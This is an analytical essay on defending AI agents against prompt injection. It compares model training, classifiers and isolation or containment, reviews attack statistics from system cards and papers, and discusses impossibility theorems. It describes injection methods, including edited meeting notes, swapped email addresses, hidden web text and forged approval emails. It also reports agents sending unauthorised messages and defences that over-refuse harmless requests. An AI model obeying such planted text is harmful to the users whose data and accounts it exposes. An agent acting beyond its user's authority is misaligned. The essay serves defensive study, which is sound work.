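# Training, filtering or isolation: the dispute over how to defend AI agents against prompt injection

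## What prompt injection is and the three kinds of defence

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. Someone other than the software's user or operator writes text that, when the model processes it, causes the model to act against the user's or operator's wishes. The text can be in an email, a web page, a shared document or a job applicant's CV. Security researchers have discussed the problem since 2022, and the potential harm has grown as developers have let language models send messages, run commands and make payments. Proposed defences fall into three broad kinds: training the model to disregard such text, screening text and actions with a separate classifier, and designing the surrounding system so that the text can do little harm even when the model follows it. Practitioners disagree about which of these to rely on most.

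### How planted text reaches an agent

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In most applications, the sequence combines the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and material the software has retrieved, such as a search result or a file. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that conventional programs keep separate inputs apart, whereas an agent holds them all in a single context. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers place markers between the parts, but the markers are also tokens, and nothing in the model's design ensures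 that it will treat the text after one marker as instructions and the text after another only as information.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions. The term has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. But most working definitions are close to the one above. Wang and colleagues describe the agent's work as a loop. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request, and may look up background material and make a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the values it needs, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. Ordinary software executes the call. The result goes back into the context, next to the developer's and the user's words, and influences the next call.

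Injected text usually enters through tool results. A chatbot without tools that follows a planted instruction will print something odd or misleading, but an agent may forward the contents of an inbox.

### Bob's document

Researchers at Google DeepMind illustrated the danger with a small office task, which the software developer Simon Willison discusses at length in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The assistant has to find the notes, extract those two details, fetch the document from the user's drive, and email it to Bob.

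Now suppose that an attacker has edited the notes. This takes no great skill if several people share the file.

The attacker might insert a sentence in the notes telling the assistant to also find the company's contracts and mail them to an outside address, which the user never requested. Alternatively, the attacker might change only the address in the notes, so that the assistant follows the user's plan but sends the right document to the wrong person. In computer science terms, the added action corrupts the control flow (which actions run and in what order), while the altered address corrupts the data flow (which values reach those actions). A defence can stop one of these attacks without stopping the other. The altered address need not involve any instruction, and an email address where the notes should have one gives a model or a person little reason for suspicion.

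### Where the term came from, and what it excludes

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3, under instructions to translate a sentence into French, obeyed a command inside the sentence instead. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In those examples the person typing into the application supplied the hostile text. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker who never used the application could plant instructions in material it would later retrieve for someone else. They called this indirect prompt injection. Their demonstrations worked against Bing's chat service, which could pick up instructions hidden from human readers on a web page. They also described a more direct route, in which the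 attacker emails the victim's assistant.

Jailbreaking is a different problem from prompt injection, although many people use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and note that injections typically target particular people, to get their private data, change their files or send email in their name. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise reserves the term for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. Others use the term more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum includes "direct" injection, where the user types the malicious input, and Willison (2024) complained in a post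 that people kept saying prompt injection when they meant jailbreaking.

The confusion matters in practice because a developer who thinks prompt injection means tricking a chatbot into embarrassing its maker will probably conclude that it is the maker's problem and connect the model to customers' email without further thought.

Attackers now use prompt injection outside demonstrations. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

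### The lethal trifecta

Some agents are much more exposed than others. Practitioners now widely cite the test in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (anything the agent reads that an attacker could have written), and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it collect the private data and send it out. Bob's assistant has all three because it can open the user's drive, reads notes that other people can edit, and sends email.

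The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. For an email agent, the Frontier Model Forum suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, narrowing the agent's access to the inbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. The Forum acknowledges that each of these makes the agent less useful. Willison also observes that when researchers reported such attacks on commercial products, vendors usually closed the route through which the data left rather than making the model immune to the planted text.

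The trifecta is a test for data theft and should not be applied much more widely. An agent that can spend money can make a fraudulent payment without access to secrets, and one that can delete files can destroy a user's work without an outgoing channel.

### Three defences applied to the notes

Training changes what the model does with the notes. The doctored file enters the context with the attacker's changes intact, and the developer relies on the model having learned from many examples to treat text in a file as information rather than as instructions. Some developers train their models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything a tool returns. When this works, the assistant ignores the request for contracts and sends Bob his document, and the user loses no functionality. It is less clear how a hierarchy helps with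 the altered address, because no lower-ranking instruction competes with the user's.

Classifiers inspect the notes or the proposed email. A classifier is a separate model, or a small probe attached to the main model's internal activity, that judges whether content is an attack or whether an action should go ahead. A classifier on the notes looks for text that resembles an injection. A classifier on the email checks whether mailing contracts to a stranger fits the user's request, so it can flag the email whatever wording in the notes produced it. Both kinds sometimes miss attacks and sometimes hold up messages that the user wanted to send.

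Isolation keeps the notes away from the model that plans the task. That model sees only the user's request and lists the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a name and an address. The planted request for contracts therefore never reaches a component that could act on it. The altered address still gets through unless another check catches it, because the plan uses the address taken from the notes.

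### Isolation and containment

Practitioners often call this last approach "architecture", but they also use that word for a different set of measures. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for commercially hosted models, discusses two systems under the heading of architectural isolation. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted data. Progent enforces permission policies on an agent's tool calls. Both work outside the model, but they limit different things, so an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

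Architectural isolation, in the strict sense, keeps untrusted content away from the planner, the component that chooses actions. Containment limits what the agent can reach or send, whatever the model has read. For Bob's document, containment might mean giving the assistant access to only one folder of the drive and a mail tool that delivers only to people in the user's contacts. Even if the assistant followed the doctored notes completely and tried to mail the contracts to the attacker, the mail tool would block the message.

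Isolation alone does not prevent the altered address, and containment alone allows any harmful action within its limits, such as sending a colleague a document that was not meant for them. *From Models to Services* points out that isolation also prevents developers from building tasks in which untrusted data must determine the next step. One example is a request to do whatever the notes assign to the user. Containment allows such tasks, but it restricts what the agent can do even when nobody is attacking it.

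In each case, ordinary code enforces the rule. Such a rule is a deterministic control, meaning that it gives the same answer every time. No phrasing in the notes can change that answer, although an engineer may still have written the wrong rule. A single product can combine isolation with containment. CaMeL, for example, also records where the address came from and can ask the user to approve a message to an unfamiliar recipient.

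### Measures, and the point in dispute

Almost every test reports two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the defence in place. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Wang and colleagues found that some defences refuse so early that the agent becomes unusable for complex work. They add that most benchmarks consist of tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full, which makes defences that block everything else look better than they are. The Bob task is easy in this way, because a planner can list the steps before anyone opens the notes.

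The attack success rate also depends heavily on the attacker and the conditions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email, disguised as a follow-up about a company restructuring, that succeeded against ChatGPT in 50% of trials. That figure is for one email and one user request, which asked for thorough research into the day's messages. Researchers therefore distinguish static attacks, which come from a fixed list, from adaptive attacks, which someone has designed or optimised against the defence under test. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive attacks measure robustness fairly. A defence may score well on a static list merely because its developers had seen similar attacks.

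A defence that stops every attack in a test can still fail in use. In August 2026 Willison discussed an evaluation that Anthropic had commissioned of its coding agent's auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether proposed actions may proceed. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent samples of what attackers will do, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level, since the upper bound after *n* failed attempts is roughly 3/*n*. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so they were not fully independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than 720 independent attempts would provide. A new type of attack could also succeed where these failed.

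Hardly anyone proposes relying on a single defence. The Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI and the National Cyber Security Centre all recommend some form of defence in depth, which means using several defences so that one can stop what another misses. The dispute is over which defence must work when the others fail. Anthropic was confident enough in auto mode to make it the default on most of its coding plans in August 2026. OpenAI reports that training defeats most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT, and adds a check on outgoing data in case an attack persuades the model. David C wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, and suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Willison accepts that training has made the leading models much harder to attack, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection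 could do irreversible damage.

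## A guaranteed limit versus a lower success rate

Training and classifiers lower the chance that an attack works, while isolation and containment aim to make particular outcomes impossible, whatever the model does. People who insist on a hard limit often rely on an argument about percentages that Willison has made for years. If that argument is sound, better test scores will not settle the dispute, because even a defence with an excellent score would be the wrong kind.

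### Why 99% might be a failing grade

Willison restated the argument in April 2025 while praising CaMeL. A developer can train a model on past injections until it detects 99% of new ones, but he wrote that this is useless because "in application security 99% is a failing grade". The argument depends on four premises, some better supported than others.

A 99% score means that a defense stopped 99% of the attacks in some collection. The score would describe the danger well if future attacks were random draws from the same collection. Accidents behave roughly like that, but attackers choose their inputs and look for the 1% that gets through.

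Willison implies, without stating it, that the attacker can also try again. Someone with a single attempt and no chance to practise would usually fail. Retrying is often easy, because an attacker can send another email, or open an account with the same product and practise there without appearing in the victim's logs. However, David C advises operators to log tool calls and respond to failed ones, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the early failures may reveal it.

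The case for a guaranteed limit over a lower success rate depends on one successful attack being enough to do serious harm. This holds when the attacker wants a password or a company's contracts, which nobody can recall once they have leaked, but much less so when the agent's worst possible mistake is giving a small voucher to the wrong customer.

Finally, Willison takes his standard for judging defenses from SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in visitors' browsers. If developers protected against these with methods that failed 1% of the time, Willison writes, "our systems would be hacked to pieces in moments". Web developers do hold themselves to that standard, but they can do so because SQL injection has a complete fix that is easy to apply. It is less obvious that the same standard makes sense where no complete fix exists.

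A 1% failure rate is also ambiguous. It could mean that one wording in a hundred works every time or, because a model's output is partly random, that any wording works one time in a hundred. In the first case, an attacker who finds the right wording can reuse it at will, while in the second the attacker has to keep trying.

### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

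1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. If *p* is 8%, that chance reaches 50% after about 8 attempts and 99% after about 55.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026 that is no longer current, describes tests with Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. In one test, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking and Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time on a single attempt. When the attacker had 200 attempts to refine its approach, it achieved 50.0% of its goals. By the formula, 200 attempts at 8% each should have let it achieve almost all of them.

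The same gap appears in other tests that Anthropic reports in the card. All the rows below are for models with extended thinking.

| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula's prediction | Goals or scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 8.0% | 200 | over 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, computer use, without safeguards | 12.0% | 200 | over 99.9% | 42.9% |
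| Opus 4.5, coding, without safeguards | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, browser, without safeguards | 20.45% | 10 | 90% | 54.2% |

The formula goes wrong because it uses the same *p* for every goal. If half the goals resist every attempt and the other half are achieved 16% of the time, the average on one attempt is still 8%, but the attacker's success rate over repeated attempts levels off at 50%. Whenever attempts are independent and *p* varies between goals, applying the formula to the average overstates the risk from repeated attempts. (Assuming independence also causes errors when people multiply the failure rates of several layers of defence.) Some tasks are much safer than the average suggests, which is mildly good news for a defender, but users whose tasks are in the vulnerable half face a higher risk than the average.

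The attempts were also not really independent, since Shade learns from its failures. This should raise its success rate over time, which makes the shortfall more surprising.

The computer-use test probably had only 14 goals, because every 200-attempt result is a multiple of one fourteenth. If so, 50% means 7 of 14, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 77%. The small number of goals would also explain why Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse after 200 attempts with safeguards than without them, since the difference is a single goal. Measurements at 1 and 200 attempts also don't show that the cumulative success rate has levelled off. If an attack failed to achieve a goal in 200 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per attempt, so a more patient attacker might succeed.

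In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic adds that the attacker in the computer-use test was unusually strong, the scenarios were simple, and the model could always discover the planted text. It expects lower attack success rates in real deployments, which is plausible, but the card includes no measurements of them.

So a weaker form of the 99% argument still holds. A low success rate on one attempt does not show whether a persistent attacker will succeed, so a developer has to measure success over many attempts, separately for each goal.

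### The cure that databases have and language models lack

A website that looks up customers by name may paste a visitor's text into a database command. If the visitor types a fragment of database code instead of a name, the database may run it, which is called SQL injection. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database engine treats whatever arrives in the blank as a value, so no wording can turn it into a command.

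David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that security professionals who know this history tend to expect an equivalent for language models. There isn't one, because a model only predicts the next token and has no blank that an engineer could seal off.

David C therefore suggests a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the program check whose authority it is using. David C considers a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so the remaining task is to reduce the likelihood and impact of the confusion. Designers should assume that an injection gives the attacker direct use of the agent's tools, and ask what the worst result would be. David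 C also passes on a rule of thumb that designers should cut an agent's privileges to match those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

Current models have no built-in boundary between data and instructions, so nobody can guarantee that a model will never confuse the two. But the phrase "inherently confusable" suggests more than this, because the lack of a boundary doesn't determine how often a model will confuse them. In the coding version of the Shade test, Anthropic found no successful attack on Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per goal. The model had apparently learned to behave as if a boundary existed in every case the attacker tried, though it could still fail on the next one. David C is fairly cautious on this point, and writes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

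This complicates Willison's comparison. A 1% failure rate is unacceptable in a defence against SQL injection partly because a developer could have had zero. Where zero is impossible, a developer can only accept some failures, limit the damage, or not build the system. David C's advice covers all three, but the worry in the post is that companies will do none of them. Websites adopted databases widely before most developers had learned to protect them, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults arrived only after about a decade of breaches.

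### Fallible staff under fixed limits

OpenAI's March 2026 post on agent design compares agents to workers whom companies trust with money and information even though outsiders regularly deceive them. A customer-service worker, for example, can issue refunds and gift cards, and some customers will lie or make threats to get them. The employer trains the worker to spot lies but expects some to succeed, so other systems cap the refunds a worker can give and flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a company would place on a human in the agent's position and build the same ones.

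This is only a partial reply to the 99% argument. On this view, failing sometimes doesn't disqualify a system, but there is still a guaranteed limit, because the cap on refunds applies however convincing the customer is.

Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a month on an agent that can refund at most $50 each time. At a 1% success rate they take up to $5,000, and at 10% up to $50,000. A large retailer might accept either loss as a cost of business. Without the cap, the retailer could infer very little from the success rate about how much it might lose.

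The comparison with staff is weaker on scale. A swindler who fools one clerk still has to fool the next, who may be more alert, and risks arrest. An AI model serves many customers at once, and text that fools it in one conversation may well fool it in thousands. Anthropic warns in its Opus 4.6 card that one malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to pick a victim. In the invented example, a wording that worked every time would cost the retailer $500,000 a month, although no single refund exceeded $50. The retailer therefore needs a limit on total refunds per day as well as a limit per customer. A daily limit is a normal control in payments, but it is easy to forget when one thinks of the agent as an employee.

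Shared models also have an advantage, because a developer who discovers a flaw can correct it for every customer at once, which no employer can do with a workforce. How much this helps depends on whether anyone notices the attack before it does its damage.

How much risk is tolerable depends on how much damage a successful attack could do, and Willison, David C and OpenAI agree on this more closely than their slogans suggest. Their shared view could be written as a formula in which expected loss equals the number of attempts times the success rate times the loss per success. In theory, cutting the success rate by a factor of ten reduces expected loss as much as cutting the loss per success by the same factor.

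A success rate is less dependable than a fixed limit because it holds only for the attacker used in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had an attack success rate of 0% in an earlier version of the computer-use test. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, which reached 78.6% of its goals in 200 attempts against the same model without additional safeguards. A properly implemented $50 cap would have stayed at $50 against both attackers. This seems to me the best reason to prefer a fixed limit where a large loss is possible, and it does not depend on the claim that 99% is always a failing grade.

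A company can set a maximum loss for refunds, but some harms, such as a leaked medical record, can't be capped, so it has to stop the agent from reaching the record or sending it anywhere. Asking the user to approve each risky step is less reliable than it looks, because people who see many requests tend to approve them out of habit.

### Claims that an agent cannot check

Two papers from 2026 go further and argue that some failure is mathematically unavoidable. Both contain valid proofs, but they are about different things, and each covers less than its title might suggest.

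Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, reject the idea that the problem is instructions hidden in data. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether that claim is true. If a defence stops outside text from influencing the agent, the agent will ignore genuine approvals as well as false ones.

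Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases by extending contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to an agent's actions. Under this theory, whether information should be passed on depends on the norms of the setting, and in particular on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions it may pass. An attacker supplies a false value for one of these elements that would make the action proper if it were true. In the case of Bob's document, the altered address is a false value for the receiver.

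The formal argument uses two situations. In one, Bob has a new email address and a colleague has entered it in the notes. In the other, the same address belongs to an attacker, who entered it there. If everything available to the agent is identical in both, including its history, its memory and the results of any checks, it must send the document with the same probability, *p*, in each. It makes a mistake with probability *p* when the address is the attacker's and 1 − *p* when it is Bob's. These error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more, and an agent that always makes the same choice given the same information is wrong every time in one of the two situations.

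The mathematics is almost immediate, so the theorem's force depends on the assumption that the two situations look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say explicitly that they do not prove such a pair exists in every deployment. A trusted check can tell the situations apart. If the assistant can look Bob up in a reliable company directory, for example, the theorem does not apply. They also argue, more broadly but informally, that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of contexts and each means of verification covers only some of them, so an agent that works entirely on its own will always have to choose between acting too readily and too rarely. I find this persuasive for agents with wide duties, such as one that handles all of a manager's correspondence, but much less so for an agent that does one job with good records to consult.

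The 50% in the theorem also applies only to ambiguous cases, and it doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed. If one in 10,000 ambiguous messages is an attack, an agent that always acts on them will be wrong once in 10,000 times, which its owner may accept. But once attackers learn that the agent always acts on a certain kind of message, they will send more of that kind.

The paper's experiments show how easily a current model accepts false claims. An email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had permission from its user only to read and summarise messages. Another copy of the model wrote emails designed to make it send a message anyway, revising them after each failure for up to 15 rounds in each of three runs. This succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails that nobody had optimised. The first email alone worked in 61.4% of cases. The successful emails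 most often contained forged evidence that the user had already given permission. The best of them also worked unchanged on other companies' models, at rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. This matters to the question of scale because an attacker can apparently practise on one model and then use the resulting emails against another.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The assistant had instructions to send messages directly when appropriate, without asking the user first. Any email it sent counted as a successful attack, so the test measured unauthorised action, not theft. More importantly, a search of the user's sent mail could have exposed many of the forgeries. The experiment therefore shows a serious weakness in how these models treat unverified claims, but it is not a case where no system could tell the two situations apart.

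Another of their experiments, which involved no attacker, suggests that a little extra information can help a lot. An email thread contained two requests. The agent had authority to carry out one but not the other, which was to send a message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

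### A theorem about rewriting prompts

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies defences called wrappers, which rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. It proves that no wrapper can have three properties together: continuity (similar prompts lead to similar rewrites), utility preservation (safe prompts pass through unchanged) and completeness (every prompt comes out safe). A computer has checked the proofs in the formal language Lean.

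A simple case shows why. Let each prompt be a point *x* on the line from 0 to 1, let its danger score be *x*, and call a prompt safe if it scores below 0.5. To preserve utility, the wrapper *D* must leave every point below 0.5 unchanged, so *D*(0.49) = 0.49, *D*(0.499) = 0.499, and so on. If *D* is continuous, *D*(0.5) must then equal 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the output for at least one prompt is unsafe. The general theorem extends this to any connected space of prompts (roughly, one that is all in one piece) that contains both safe and unsafe prompts, as long as the danger score is continuous.

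In the same example, a wrapper can avoid the theorem's limit by leaving everything below 0.5 unchanged and sending everything else to 0. This wrapper preserves utility and makes every prompt safe, but it is not continuous because it jumps at 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues give this counterexample to show that their theorem needs continuity. A filter that blocks any prompt above a threshold makes the same kind of jump, so the theorem does not cover ordinary classifiers that accept or reject prompts. The researchers also exclude training, changes to the model's design, filters on its output and human review.

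Real prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so continuity may not mean anything for them. Bhatt and colleagues anticipate this objection with a version of their result for finite sets. It shows that a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all prompts safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This conclusion is much milder, because it allows a perfect defence. Such a defence loses the difference between an attack and the harmless prompt that replaces it, so operators who want a record of attacks have to make it before the wrapper rewrites the prompt.

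The failure that the main theorem guarantees may be harmless, because it occurs exactly at the threshold, where the model might refuse politely. A stronger theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but only if the danger score rises faster near the threshold than the wrapper can reduce it. The condition is *G* > ℓ(*K* + 1), where *G* is the steepness of the rise, *K* limits how far the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes in the direction the wrapper moves a prompt.

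The researchers checked this on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour with 82 filled cells, 66 of them unsafe. Their main check used a wrapper that changes nothing, so it was bound to leave all 66 unsafe. They also built a smooth wrapper that moved prompts across the map but hardly towards safety, and the three cells that the theorem predicted would remain unsafe did so. Abrupt wrappers that could move a prompt eight or more steps across the map left no unsafe cells. The map records how the model responds to more or less veiled requests for unsafe content, which is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection. These results don't cast doubt on the proof, but they provide little evidence about the defences that companies use.

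Neither paper rules out training that makes successful attacks rarer, or classifiers that catch most of the rest. Neither gives a failure rate for any product. Both frameworks also allow a guaranteed limit on a specific action. For example, a mail tool that delivers only to the user's contacts refuses both Bob's new address and the attacker's, without trying to tell them apart. In the terms of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, the designer has set *p* to zero for unfamiliar addresses. The attacker never receives the document by that route, and neither does Bob until the user adds his new address.

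## Training models to rank instructions by source

Training is meant to stop a model from writing a harmful email in the first place, whereas a mail tool with a fixed list of recipients blocks the email whatever led the model to write it. Since a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, developers try to teach it one by example. If this worked perfectly, an agent could read anything and do any task safely. In practice, training defeats most attacks, but models learn to recognize instructions partly by how a text sounds, not only by where it came from.

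### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

The idea of ranking sources comes from OpenAI. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. It ranked the developer's system message highest, followed by the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and finally tool results.

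A model that obeyed only the top rank would be useless, because users have to give instructions too. Wallace and colleagues therefore wanted the model to follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is aligned with those above it. Otherwise the model should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it cannot proceed without following it. If a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, for example, a customer's request to speak Spanish is aligned, but a demand for a car at $1 is misaligned. A question about fluid dynamics is also misaligned because it has no connection with selling cars, even though it contradicts nothing.

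To make aligned examples, the researchers had a model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For misaligned examples, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction.

The rule for web browsing was simpler and treated every instruction in a search result as misaligned. A second model, rewarded for misleading the model being trained, inserted instructions into search results. The correct answer was still the one from the original example, before the instructions were added.

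This method works only when the attack adds something. With Bob's document, a developer can work out what the assistant would have done without the added request for contracts, and train it to do that. If the attacker has instead replaced Bob's address, removing the attacker's text leaves no address at all, so there is no correct email to train towards.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy trained the same way without them. The examples improved robustness by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than the browser. Simply describing the hierarchy in the system message was much less effective. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

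### Separate channels

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to give language models something like the parameterised queries that protect databases. An application supplies its prompt and data separately. Ordinary code deletes anything in the data that matches a reserved marker, then joins the prompt and data with those markers, so an attacker cannot forge the markers. This part of the defence is deterministic, but the model's response to the markers is learned.

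To teach that habit, the researchers left half of their training examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example included data, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data, sometimes after a fake answer that made the original task look finished. The correct output was still the answer to the original prompt. The added instructions didn't have to be malicious, because the model can learn the same rule from harmless ones.

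Researchers tested two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, with attacks designed to make them print a particular word. The best handwritten attack worked 96% of the time against the undefended models. After training, no handwritten attack worked more than 2% of the time, and the models remained about as useful as before. But when the attacker could use the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that worked, the attack still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. Outsiders cannot run that search directly on a commercial model whose weights are secret. A different attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the injection, needs no such access and succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral.

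### Preference training

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this weakness to what StruQ optimises. Let *x* be an input that contains an injection, *d* the desired response, and π(*d* | *x*) the probability that the model gives it. StruQ minimises

−log π(*d* | *x*),

which rewards the model for making the desired response more likely. It doesn't mention the response the attacker wants. A model can produce an astronomical number of different texts, so raising the probability of one good answer may take very little away from a particular bad one.

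SecAlign therefore includes the hijacked response, *h*, in the objective. With π₀ for the model as it was before this training, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(*d* | *x*) / π₀(*d* | *x*)] − β log[π(*h* | *x*) / π₀(*h* | *x*)] ).

Each fraction compares how likely a response is now with how likely it was at the start of training. The loss falls when the desired response becomes more likely relative to the hijacked one. The logistic function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1 in the experiments, sets how strongly the loss reacts. Measuring both responses against π₀ also discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training left the log-probability of *d* unchanged and lowered that of *h* by 50, the loss would be about 0.007.

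In one example, the prompt is a request for a Python function, and the data contain a description of a test for prime numbers, followed by a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The desired response is the code, and the hijacked response is "No, dinosaurs are extinct." Both responses come from an existing collection of questions and answers, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

The strongest attacks succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct with SecAlign, compared with 27% with StruQ. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 8% and 45%. SecAlign's training data contained only crude attacks, so the models had learned something more general than the examples. But the test was narrow, since it counted an attack as successful only if the response began with the word "hacked", and neither model was operating real tools.

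*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) extends the method to agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and bank payments, it cut the success rate of static attacks on the open model Qwen3.6-27B from 26.7% to 2.2% and lowered utility by about two points. However, an adaptive attack reported in *SecOPD* (2026) succeeded 94.0% of the time against the same defence.

### Training against a live attacker

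OpenAI returned to the hierarchy in March 2026 with a public set of training tasks, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe in *IH-Challenge*. The ranks are now system, developer, user and tool, and OpenAI writes the system message. Guo and colleagues also define precisely how a model should apply the ranks. The model starts with all possible responses and works down from the top rank. At each rank, it keeps only the remaining responses that satisfy that rank's instructions. If none do, it skips those instructions and keeps all the remaining responses.

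Taken literally, this rule fails in the case of Bob's document. The assistant can send Bob his document and also mail the contracts to the attacker, so under the rule it should do both. A ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but many injections don't conflict with anything the user said. The rule gives the right result only if a higher-ranked instruction already excludes actions that nobody requested or denies tool results any authority. The 2024 version avoided the problem by treating unrelated instructions as misaligned.

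The tasks are kept easy, such as never revealing a PIN or always answering in a certain format, so that a model fails only by obeying the wrong source. A short program marks each response, because the model being trained might learn to fool a second model used as a judge. Some tasks look forbidden but are harmless, and refusing them counts as failure. When Guo and colleagues left these out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, a drop that a test of robustness alone would have missed.

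An attacking model generates the attacks during training. It proposes a message, tests it on the current version of the defending model, and uses the result to revise the message, repeating this until it runs out of attempts. The defending model then trains on the final message. As the defending model improves, the attacker has to find messages that are harder to resist.

This raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models, usually offering $510 for each combination of model and task type, split among those who succeeded. The attackers, who could refine their attacks as they went, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the retrained model and 33 against the original. Most of these tasks involved conflicts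 between a user and a developer, so they are only indirect evidence about text planted in a web page. The retrained model resisted every attack in OpenAI's internal set of agent injections, up from 44% for the original, but that set was static. Conversational quality fell slightly. When the researchers froze the retrained model and trained a new attacker against it, the attacker's success rate rose steadily.

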